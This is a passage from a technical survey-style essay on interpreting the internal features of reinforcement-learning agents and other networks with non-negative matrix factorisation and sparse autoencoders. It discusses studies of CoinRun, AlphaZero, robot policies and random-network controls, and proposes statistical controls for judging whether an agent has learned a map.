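Most deep agents contain layers of units rather than a table of expected visits that an analyst could factor. Each input, such as a video frame, sets every unit to some level of activity. While the agent plays, an analyst can record this activity in a table X, with one row per moment and one column per unit. The factorisation X ≈ ΦH has the same form as before, but each row of H now lists units instead of future visits, so the factors contain predictions only if the units do. Even in the best case, where X equals the successor representation (SR), the analyst would face the same choice between several exact readings as in the five-state world.

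### Obstacles and coins in a video game

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. The agent sees one 64 × 64 pixel frame at a time and has no memory. Its network outputs a probability for each action, plus a value. Since the coin is the only reward, the value is the discounted probability of reaching it, which amounts to one column of the SR.

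The network starts with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every place in the image. The third layer, which the researchers studied, has 32 filters. Each filter's output, called a channel, is never negative because the network replaces negative values with zero. The researchers sampled a few thousand frames and applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to a table with one row for each place in each frame and one column for each channel. NMF therefore had no information about where in the image each row came from. To label a factor, they looked at the image patches where it was strongest.

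With K = 16, the labels included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "left edge of box". Others were mixed, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and several factors responded to the ends of platforms.

A part can be easy to name and still have little effect on the agent, so Hilton and colleagues also factored each channel's contribution to the value. They raised the layer's activity from zero to its actual level in small steps, measured at each step how sensitive the value was to each channel, and multiplied the average sensitivity by the activity. The contributions add up to the value minus what it would be if the layer's activity were zero. Some are negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative amounts in separate rows before applying NMF. When they used four factors, the factors corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixture of the agent itself and enemies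 moving right.

These parts helped explain some of the agent's mistakes. In one frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

### Removing one part from the network

Hilton and colleagues also tested two parts by removing them. Let v be the direction of a part, which is its row in H. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by the matrix

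I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which subtracts the component along v from the activity before the next layer uses it. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character had hit when it failed.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw part | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
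| Without the left-moving enemy part | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw part made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and hardly changed the rates of other failures. The second edit was slightly less precise, since failures at enemies moving right also rose, though Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction. Each edit serves as a control for the other, because general damage to the network would have raised all the failure rates.

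The last row shows that the buzzsaw edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It had about 39% of the effect of making them invisible. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the part does not include.

The directions that NMF found were almost single channels, so each edit did little more than switch one channel off. The channels are preferred axes in this layer of CoinRun's network because the step that sets negative values to zero acts on each channel separately, so mixing channels before that step would generally change the network's behaviour. The successor features in earlier sections have no preferred axes, because any invertible mixture of them gives the same values.

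### The number of levels and the readability of the parts

Only the third convolutional layer gave many readable parts, and only when the agent had trained on many levels. Hilton and colleagues varied the number of training levels and trained two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged, for eight parts per agent, whether each part responded consistently to the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense.

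| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Parts judged readable (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62–64% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97–98% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judgements were noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher's score was 52.5% and the other's was 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied levels force a network to learn general features, which are easier to read, but they consider this hypothesis highly unproven.

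The agents trained on few levels are especially relevant to the search for a map. In the 100-level example, the agent's value rose smoothly through a level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained. To do that, it would have to recognise where it was. Its parts focused on background objects, and the judges counted such parts as unreadable because the background should not affect the value. But in a memorised level, a background object can serve as a landmark. Plotting these parts over the 100 levels would show whether they mark particular places. If they do, the scoring rule penalised the features that come closest to a map.

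### Chess moves in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2021) applied NMF to its fully trained network, which processes a position in 20 successive blocks. Each block outputs 256 non-negative numbers for each of the 64 squares. For each block, they stacked the squares of 10,000 positions into a table of 640,000 rows and 256 columns and factored it with K = 36, which gave 720 factors across the 20 blocks. Since each row belongs to a square, they could draw a factor's strength on the board.

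They describe a few factors with a clear chess meaning:

- Some factors mark squares that the player's pieces, or the opponent's, can reach by a diagonal move. In the first block they cover moves of at most three squares, and only towards the upper right. Longer moves appear in later blocks, because each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares.
- A factor in the third block counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square.
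- Another factor seems to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that the activity at a square may no longer refer to that square, or that a factor may be too complex to understand without the earlier blocks. In the 2022 journal version, they note a similar limit for their probes, which are simple models trained to predict known chess concepts from the activity. For most concepts, accuracy rises early in the network and then levels off or falls, so these human concepts do not account for the later blocks either.

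The researchers did not change the network to test any factor, and they consider an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. Their labels are therefore weaker evidence than those for CoinRun, although the labels held for most of the 50 randomly chosen positions they displayed.

The factors for possible moves resemble predictive features because they mark where a piece could be one move later. But each factor is a pattern over the squares of a single position, whereas a state in chess is a whole position. None of the factors McGrath and colleagues describe groups positions into regions or shows which kinds of position are likely to follow.

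*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later study of AlphaZero, searched the network's activity for concepts that people did not already have, representing each as a sparse direction. The researchers kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it, then gave four grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts. This tests readability by whether people can learn and apply a concept, even if they have no name for it.

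### From NMF to sparse autoencoders

NMF suited both networks because the chosen layers had no negative activity. Many layers in newer networks have negative activity, and they may also represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition. The usual tool for such layers is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

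An SAE has two steps. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes a code with one number per feature:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then rebuilds x from the features' directions u₁, …, uₘ and a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)u₁ + … + fₘ(x)uₘ

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions together to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + … + fₘ(x))

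averaged over the recorded activity. The second term keeps most of the code at zero, provided that the directions have a fixed length. A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, has no penalty and instead keeps only the K largest entries of each code. (This K is the number of active features, not the rank.)

Apart from the constant c, this is again X ≈ ΦH, with the codes as the rows of Φ and the directions as the rows of H. Semi-non-negative factorisation lies between NMF and SAEs. The table gives the typical use of each method.

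| | NMF | Semi-non-negative factorisation | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded activity | Non-negative | Any sign | Any sign |
| Code (Φ) | Non-negative | Non-negative | Non-negative |
| Feature directions (H) | Non-negative | Any sign | Any sign |
| Number of features | Fewer than units | Fewer than units | More than units |
| Source of zeros in the code | The constraint | The constraint, sometimes with a penalty | A penalty or a cap |
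| Code for a new input | Solve a least-squares problem | Solve a least-squares problem | One pass through the encoder |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, adds that NMF solutions are guaranteed to be unique under conditions such as the presence of anchors, while SAE results depend on training settings and have identifiability problems. However, NMF requires a lot of computation when there are many features.

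The four-room world shows why describing a layer's activity can take more features than the layer has units. Suppose an agent's layer has two units, one for the "north against south" eigenvector and one for the "west against east" eigenvector. The activity is (1, 1) in the north-west room, (1, −1) in the north-east, (−1, −1) in the south-east and (−1, 1) in the south-west. An SAE with four features can give each room its own direction of length 1. The code is then 1.41 for the current room's feature and zero for the rest.

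Four features for north, south, west and east also reproduce the activity exactly, with two features active at a time. Their penalty is 2 in every state, compared with 1.41 for the room features, so training would favour the room features. But if the analyst allows only two features, an exact SAE can use one for "north" and one for "west", with c = (−1, −1). As with NMF, the number of features determines the interpretation. In all these cases the layer has just two signed units, so finding a feature for each room does not show that the network contains a separate room detector.

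### Semi-non-negative factorisation in practice

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) uses semi-non-negative factorisation as an alternative to SAEs in language models. It factors the activity of single layers into 100 to 400 features. The algorithm alternates between an ordinary least-squares update for the signed directions and a multiplicative update, like Lee and Seung's, for the non-negative code. It then keeps only the largest entries of each direction, so that each feature involves a limited group of units.

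More than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to sentences about their supposed concept than to neutral ones. Shafran and colleagues also amplified each feature while the model was writing, which steered the text towards the concept better than features from large published SAEs did. Barez and colleagues caution that systematic large-scale comparisons are still scarce.

*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) finds the code of a new input by solving a least-squares problem with non-negative weights and an L1 penalty, so the method needs no encoder. It also compares the method with K-means clustering, in which exactly one feature is active for each input. In the terms used for taxi trips, K-means is hard aggregation, and semi-non-negative factorisation is a soft version that lets an input belong to several groups at once.

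### A game with hidden rules

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied an SAE to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR). The agent sees a board of nine coloured shapes and puts one shape at a time into one of four buckets. The game accepts or rejects each move according to a hidden rule. The study used two possible rules, which never assigned a shape to the same bucket, so the agent could identify the rule from the result of its first move. It usually began with its preferred rule and switched to the other after a rejection.

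The researchers trained the SAE on the activity of the layer's 256 units at the moments when the agent chose a shape or a bucket. They do not give the total number of features, but one feature they show is numbered 8720, so there were probably more than 30 per unit. They added a third term to the loss, which rewards a code from which a simple model can predict the agent's choice. This makes the SAE more likely than an ordinary one to learn features about actions.

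To measure readability, the researchers chose a concept, such as "the agent picks bucket 2", and collected every feature with a precision of at least 0.8 for that concept. Precision is the share of a feature's activations during which the concept is true. They then calculated recall, the share of the concept's occurrences in which at least one of the collected features was active. The test used 10,000 held-out samples of activity.

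| Concepts | Recall | Precision of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive than it looks. When any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent picked that bucket only about half the time, because the features' errors add up. Rare features may also have inflated the recall. If the agent uses the four buckets equally often, a feature that is active only once has a one-in-four chance of perfect precision for a given bucket. Tan and colleagues do not mention a minimum number of activations or a separate set of samples for choosing the features.

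Some features seem to describe the agent's strategy. One is active at the start of episodes when the agent puts a circle into bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time, as would be expected if the agent were testing one rule. Tan and colleagues did not test whether changing a feature would change the agent's moves.

### Features that accompany a robot's failure

Several groups have applied SAEs to vision-language-action policies, which control robots by taking camera images and an instruction in words and outputting movements. These policies learn largely from recorded demonstrations. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) studies OpenVLA, a policy with seven billion parameters, in ten simulated household tasks. The researchers recorded 500 attempts, of which 51.6% succeeded, and trained a TopK SAE with 2,048 features, 64 of them active at a time. The SAE had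 half as many features as an OpenVLA layer has units (4,096).

They first tested whether the features predict failure, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. On held-out attempts, the features scored 0.81 and the original activity 0.80. They also estimated when each failure became unavoidable by restarting the simulator from saved moments and letting the policy try again. Before that point, the features still scored 0.71. However, the alarms were not very practical, because a setting that caught 88% of failures in time also raised a false alarm in 64% of successful attempts.

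Rogers and colleagues then looked for individual features associated with success or failure. For each feature, they selected the 30 attempts in which its sustained activity was highest. For feature 480, 29 of these attempts were failures across four tasks, often with the gripper almost motionless near its target. For feature 1578, 28 were successes, and the feature was active while the robot carried an object to a basket.

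Two things could make a feature falsely appear to signal failure. Failed attempts run until a time limit, so a feature has more time to reach a high peak in them. Three of the four strongest failure features also had all their top attempts in one task, where only 6 of 50 attempts succeeded. If a feature only detected that task and ranked the task's attempts at random, its top attempts would still include at least 29 failures about 3% of the time. With 2,048 features to choose from, some could do this by chance. Feature 480 is better evidence because it covers several tasks.

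A separate model wrote descriptions of the features from video clips, and another judged from each description whether the feature should be active in new clips. Across 12 feature-task pairs, the average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 using descriptions of other features. Feature 480 had a different description in one of its tasks, where the robot was holding a mug near a microwave.

Rogers and colleagues describe the features as markers of an outcome, not causes, and did not test whether changing the features affects the outcome. They recorded activity at layer 0 and averaged it over the parts of the image. A feature this early in the network may simply describe a scene that often precedes failure, such as a gripper stuck beside a pot, even if the policy does not predict failure.

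### Naming features and clamping them

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, set stricter conditions for naming a feature and changed some features while the robot was moving. They studied three policies and gave each SAE four times as many features as the layer has units, or 16,384 features for OpenVLA. They encoded each image patch, word and part of the coming action separately instead of averaging over a frame.

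The researchers listed concepts in advance. Some describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and others the next movement, such as "move up". A feature gets a name only if its precision is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05, and it is active at least 50 times. The name must then pass the same test on new episodes, where no single episode may supply more than half of the activations. These conditions exclude rare features that match a concept by chance, which may have affected the results for GOHR.

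On OpenVLA, 15 to 31 features per group of tasks still matched a named movement when the starting positions were new, and 13 to 28 still matched a named situation. No individual unit or random direction kept a match of either kind. The named features make up less than 0.4% of the total. An earlier study by Swann and colleagues classed fewer than 0.5% of OpenVLA features as general, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to that study's averaging over each frame. The two shares are not directly comparable, because Ahmed and colleagues counted only features that matched their list.

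To test a named feature, they clamped it, holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded activity while the robot moved. On OpenVLA this worked for 12 of 14 combinations of movement and task group. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92, and for shifts in position, the arm ended 5 to 22 centimetres further in that direction after 20 steps. Clamping other features or random directions in the same way had little effect.

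On another policy, π0.5, clamping moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Clamping the feature named for movement along +x lowered the share of such steps from 0.36 to 0.06, although the name was accurate on new episodes. Probes trained with labels pointed the same wrong way. Clamping a feature associated with the opposite movement, which was too imprecise to be named, raised the share to 1.00. So a feature can predict a movement accurately and still push the robot the other way. Similar reversals could exist wherever no one has tested the labels by changing the features, as with AlphaZero and GOHR.

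Even a successful clamp does not show that the network uses the clamped feature as a separate unit. In the four-room example with two signed units, pushing the activity towards the north-west room changes both units, so an agent that used only "north" and "west" would respond just as well as one with a detector for that room.

Ahmed and colleagues also used the named features to detect failures. On π0.5 in simulation, the named features reached an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.988 for the full activity. A language model then used the recorded named features to write an explanation of each failure, for example that the policy decided to close the gripper without ever representing the bowl as grasped. On OpenVLA, these explanations gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. The low recall floor may be part of the reason, because a feature can be named for a concept while missing 95%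 of its occurrences. The feature's inactivity is therefore weak evidence that the policy does not represent the concept.

### Phases of a task, but seldom a map

The robot features for situations resemble the parts that Earle and colleagues found in the taxi domain, where one part covered all the states with the passenger in the taxi. "Bowl grasped" likewise covers many arm positions, and the robot can enter that group only by closing the gripper on the bowl. But the taxi parts came from solutions to tasks, which depend on how the states are connected, and the robot features come with no such information. An analyst who finds "gripper near bowl" and "bowl grasped" still has to work out whether the policy represents one as leading to the other. Ahmed and colleagues clamped only features associated with movements, so they did not test whether the features for situations affect the policy's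 actions.

Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) came closer to this question in *Beyond Task Success* by asking whether features refer to the future. They compared seven robot policies. Three choose actions directly, and the other four, called world-action models, also learn to predict future observations. For each policy, they trained TopK autoencoders on the activity for vision, for actions and, where it existed, for the imagined future. A classifier trained on hand-labelled features then sorted all the active features into three types. Memorised features belong to particular episodes or objects, reactive features describe the current situation across many episodes, and predictive features carry information about later states or actions.

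The classifier used seven measures, three of which concern the future:

- how closely a feature's direction matches the network's activity at later moments, taking the best match within a fixed period;
- how often a feature that is active now is still active some steps later;
- how much of the variation in the next actions the feature's strength explains.

Predictive structure was clearest in the model that predicts future images before it chooses an action. The features of models that use prediction only during training were more like those of the direct policies. Mai and colleagues also found that a model producing actions and future observations together contained more information about whole movements, but in a more entangled form.

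The first two measures can be high for a feature that predicts nothing. Household scenes change slowly, so a feature for "mug on the table" matches the activity a few steps later because the mug is still there. Subtracting its match with the current activity would remove much of this effect. A feature for a map of states would also have to predict different futures from different situations, as the rows of the SR do, and a single average per feature cannot show that.

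## Readable features in untrained networks

A feature that a person can name may come from the network's input and architecture, without any training. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, tested this for features that mark places by showing views of a virtual room to networks that had not been trained to navigate. Even the networks with random weights contained units that resembled place cells.

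### A virtual laboratory

The room was modelled on a laboratory for animal experiments. A simulated agent moved over a 17 × 17 grid of points and took 24 pictures at each, one every 15 degrees. The grid covered about 6% of the room's floor, so neighbouring points had very similar views. Luo and colleagues fed the pictures one at a time to three networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. They used each network both after training on photographs and with random weights.

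They then sorted the units by criteria from neuroscience. A place unit has at least one patch of activity that covers between 10 pixels and half the area. A direction unit strongly prefers one heading, and a border unit is much more active near one wall than in the centre. They present the results as pie charts for each layer, without a total count. In VGG-16, the network they describe in most detail, many units in both early and late layers met the criteria. Most units responded to a mixture of properties, often place and direction.

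A layer's activity also contained the agent's position. Luo and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the activity to the agent's coordinates, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. They fitted the regression on the views from 30% of the points and tested it on the rest. For every network, trained or untrained, it did much better than random guesses or always answering with the centre of the area. The trained VGG-16 was more accurate than the untrained one. A layer's accuracy had no clear relation to the kinds of unit it contained.

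### Why random weights give localised units

Let x(s) be the view from point s, written as a list of pixel values with the average view subtracted. A unit in the first layer computes w·x(s) from its weights w. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², then, averaged over all such units,

E[(w·x(s)) (w·x(s′))] = σ² x(s)·x(s′)

The correlation between a random unit's sums at two points equals the cosine of the angle between the two views. Neighbouring points have similar views, so the sum changes smoothly across the floor.

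A threshold turns this smooth surface into patches. Suppose the views all have the same length and a unit is active only where its sum is more than one standard deviation above zero. The unit is then active at 16% of the points on average, or 46 of the 289. Because the sum is smooth, these points tend to form one patch or a few. If one pixel is one grid point, any patch of 10 to 144 points meets the criterion for a place unit, so many random units should pass.

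The argument depends on the input. If an agent receives only its cell number, coded as one input per cell, any two cells have unrelated inputs. Random weights would then give scattered activity, so localised features would be better evidence of learning.

Successor features can add structure even if the features φ are random. In the five-state world, the successor representation (SR), M, multiplies a difference between the two rooms by 3.57 and leaves a difference between two states in the same room unchanged. If an agent with fixed random φ learned its successor features correctly, they would therefore separate the rooms more clearly than φ does. The agent would have learned how the states connect without learning how to represent them.

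### Removing the place units

To test whether the place units mattered, Luo and colleagues removed the most place-like ones, refitted the regression and measured the error. They did the same for direction and border units. The error hardly changed even when they removed a large share of the units, and removing the same number at random gave similar results. Removing the units with the largest regression weights raised the error more, but the remaining units still carried some information about position.

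This shows that the information is spread over many units, though the test is easy to pass. The fitting data contain about 2,100 views, while the second-to-last layer of VGG-16 has 4,096 units. With half of them removed, the layer still has almost one unit per view. The regression is also refitted after each removal. When Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw part from the CoinRun network, they left the later layers unchanged, so the agent could not compensate.

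Three referees objected to the conclusions about the brain in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, in comments eLife published with the paper. One pointed out that the cells in rodents keep working in the dark, where these networks would have no input. Another argued that the direction units respond to particular visual features and that the border units seem to respond to a wall seen from one angle. Place units without a preferred direction would be the most convincing, but they were a small minority. This referee also wrote that a control is not enough without evidence that the real cells do no better than the control.

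In their reply, Luo and colleagues described the networks as null models, not as a theory of the brain. They want researchers to compare a supposed cell type with such a model before claiming that it has a special role. The same comparison is reasonable for the features of artificial agents, and easier to make, since anyone with the code can create an untrained copy of the agent. The referee's point also applies, because the trained agent's features may still be much clearer than the copy's.

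### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in language models, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used models from the open Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the activity of both the normal models and copies with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a separate language model wrote a description from example texts, then used it to judge which words in new examples had been correctly marked as activating the feature.

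In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, and in the largest model the curves overlapped. Scores were near chance, however, in a further control that gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared.

The features from random models were readable because many responded to a single word. One was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical training equipment or sports shoes. A random network's activity is similar each time it receives the same word, just as it is for neighbouring points in a room.

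Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the models. They calculated how a feature's activity is divided among different tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and took the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the activity that falls on token t. H is zero for a feature that responds to one token and rises as the activity spreads. In trained models it increased from layer to layer, while in random models it stayed low. Only trained models had features with both high entropy and a good description.

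Two earlier studies had found a difference in readability between the features of trained and random models. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained from random one-layer models by their description scores, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The chess result is encouraging for work on agents. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, does not correspond to a single input symbol the way "trainers" corresponds to a word, so a random network is less likely to produce it. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores fail to prove that SAEs have found something learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

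### Random parts in the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and instead held part of the SAE at or near random values. This was either the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, or the feature directions. The table shows the results for one common type of SAE, with an average of 160 active features.

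| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy with one feature | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The third column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature to detect a concept, where 0.5 is chance. The last column measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

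Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match fully trained SAEs, but in their headline comparison they use whichever random version scored best on each measure. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 41 of the 60 comparisons on the other two measures, although each average came from only three runs.

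The version with directions close to their random start is also only partly random, because the SAE still had plenty of room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it could still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature it needed to represent, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

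The SAE with nearly random directions scored 0.88 on automatically written descriptions, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. But its encoder was still trained, and the description score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The SAE with a random encoder is a fairer control, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Training therefore improved readability a good deal, though a random encoder on a trained model still gave many features that someone could name.

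In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A factorisation with a small error can therefore miss most of the parts that generated the data.

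### How reliable the scores are

A difference of 0.02 between two description scores is close to the smallest the method can detect. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so two single scores must be about 0.016 apart for the difference to be reliable.

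Training adds more variation to the scores. Chanin trained four similar SAE variants with three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise, and four of those measured how well the SAE reconstructed the activity. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed. On two benchmarks that test the effects of removing features, SAEs scored lower at some settings the longer they trained.

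A feature with a good description can also fail to respond to many texts that fit it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used a language model to write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then counted how often the feature responded. Of 1,347 features with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts. Poor imitation does not explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it. Similarly, a feature in a building might be active only in the north-west room but inactive in half of that room's cells.

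### An untrained copy of the agent

These results suggest several controls for factoring an agent's state features. The first is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the agent, with the same recorded observations, number of factors K and rules for naming a factor. If the untrained copy's factors match the rooms as well as the trained agent's do, the match is not evidence of learning. If the trained agent's factors match much better, the architecture and the appearance of the rooms cannot fully explain the match.

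The untrained copy needs weights on a realistic scale. Heap and colleagues tried both the models' original starting weights and new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The new random weights gave results closer to those of the trained models, so they are the stricter control.

The comparison between trained and untrained networks would be clearer if the two halves of a room had walls of different colours. An untrained network would tend to separate the halves because they look different, whereas an agent that has learned how the states connect might group them because they are connected.

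The untrained-network control does not apply to tables that researchers compute from a floor plan, as in the work of Earle and colleagues and most of the work of Yu and Lengyel, because no network produces them. Those tables need controls that change the transitions.

### Shuffled transitions and a plain random walk

An agent might learn to see well without learning which states follow which. To test for this, the analyst can shuffle the next states in the training record, so that each state is followed by one drawn at random from the whole record. This keeps the number of visits to each state but destroys the connections. If φ̄ is the average of the features over the record, an agent with features φ that learns from the shuffled record should arrive at

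ψ(s) = φ(s) + γφ̄ / (1 − γ)

The second term is the same for every state, so the successor features differ between states only where φ does. Any room that still appears in the factors comes from how the agent encodes its observations. If the rooms disappear, they depended on the transitions.

Shuffling leaves a table with no structure except the visit counts. In the five-state world, every entry of M − I becomes 1.8, and a single part reproduces the table exactly. An analyst who asks for two parts will still get two, which show what the algorithm produces when there are no rooms to find. In Yu and Lengyel's hierarchical table, busy doorways would keep their large columns after shuffling. If the factors still peaked at doorways, visit counts would be enough to explain the peaks.

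Comparing the agent with a random walk tests whether its factors reflect more than the floor plan. The analyst computes the SR of a uniform random walk on the same floor plan and factors it with the same K. If the agent's factors look the same, they describe the walls and doors and are not evidence of its goals or habits. The agent may still have learned well, since one that explored at random and learned perfectly would match exactly. Yu and Lengyel made this comparison, and their hierarchical factors looked different from the random walk's.

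### Repeated fits

Another control is to run the factorisation many times from different random starts and match the factors between runs. A standard matching algorithm pairs the factors from two runs to maximise their total similarity. This rules out factors that depend on the random start. For example, the arcs on the ring of 256 states that Earle and colleagues factored should begin at different places in different runs.

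SAEs often fail a test of this kind. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, as evidence that the features an SAE learns depend on its random initialisation. Maps may well have a similar problem, because non-negative factors are ambiguous.

Cosine similarity and correlation can miss important differences between readings. The two exact readings of the five-state world, Φ = A and Φ = AC, differ on whether state 1 belongs to one room or to both, yet their matching columns have a cosine similarity of 0.91 and a correlation of exactly 1. An analyst who reported only these numbers would conclude that the readings agreed. Reporting each factor's sparseness as well would reveal the difference, because the columns of A are much sparser than those of AC.

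Agreement between runs also means little if every run starts from the same singular vectors, since the algorithm would then produce the same result each time. Refitting one table tests only the factorisation. To find out whether the parts depend on the agent's random initialisation, the analyst has to train several agents with different initialisations and compare their factors.

### A localisation score fixed in advance

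Anyone who looks through many factors will usually find a few that resemble rooms. To guard against this, the analyst can list the regions and choose a score before seeing any factor, then report the score for all of them. A simple version uses two numbers. The first is the share of a factor's total weight that lies inside the region. The second is the factor's coverage, which is the effective dimension of its entries inside the region divided by the number of states there. The table gives both numbers for room A (states 1 and 2) of the five-state world.

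| Factor | Share inside room A | Coverage of room A |
|---|---|---|
| First column of A | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| First column of AC | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| State 1 alone | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Same value everywhere | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Judging by the share alone would favour the trivial factorisation, in which each state is its own part, while judging by coverage alone would favour a factor that is the same everywhere. In a room of 25 cells, each factor in the trivial factorisation would have a coverage of only 0.04.

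The analyst then needs to know what score to expect by chance. To estimate this, the analyst can move each factor a random distance across the floor plan, which keeps its shape but breaks its relation to the walls. If each real factor is assigned to the region where it scores best, each moved factor must also be assigned to its own best region. If a patch scores no higher in its original position than after these moves, it is localised, but its edges do not follow the rooms. Scrambling a factor's values over the floor is too weak a test, because any smooth patch would beat its scrambled version, just as even random language models beat the control with inconsistent word vectors.

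## Testing whether an agent uses the map that was read from it

A factor can match a room, and match it better than chance or an untrained network would, without playing any part in the agent's choices. A reader of an agent's features may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Information:** someone can work out the layout, or the agent's place in it, from the features.
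- **Map:** the features themselves reflect how the states connect, for example by giving similar codes to states with similar futures.
- **Use:** the agent's choices depend on those features.

### A room that anyone can read and the agent ignores

In the earlier corridor of five cells, cells 1 and 2 are in room A, the door is in cell 3, and cells 4 and 5 are in room B. The goal is always in cell 5. The agent's network has two units. One is always 1, and the other, a, is 1 in room A, ½ at the door and 0 in room B. The agent steps right whenever the score 2 + 0 × a is positive, so it always walks right. We can read the room from a without error, and a has exactly the shape of a good factor. But setting a to zero does not change what the agent does, because a has zero weight in the score.

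If the score is 1 + a instead, the unit affects the score but still not the route, since the score stays between 1 and 2. Forcing a down to −2 makes the score −1 and turns the agent round, but a never falls below 0 without intervention. An intervention outside a feature's normal range can therefore make the feature look important when it never affects the agent's ordinary behaviour.

Features can also contain information without forming a map. Suppose an agent receives only its cell number, coded as one input per cell. A probe trained with a room label for every cell will predict the room perfectly, but it would learn a random grouping of the cells just as well, because the grouping comes from the labels. A simple check is to train the probe on half the cells and test it on the rest, where it can succeed only if the features group the cells by room.

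### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained agents without vision to walk to a given point in a building (*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, 2023). The agents knew the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start, but could detect a wall only by failing to move forward. Each agent had a recurrent network that carried a memory from step to step. The agents earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping there. The researchers tested them on 1,008 journeys in 18 buildings they had never visited.

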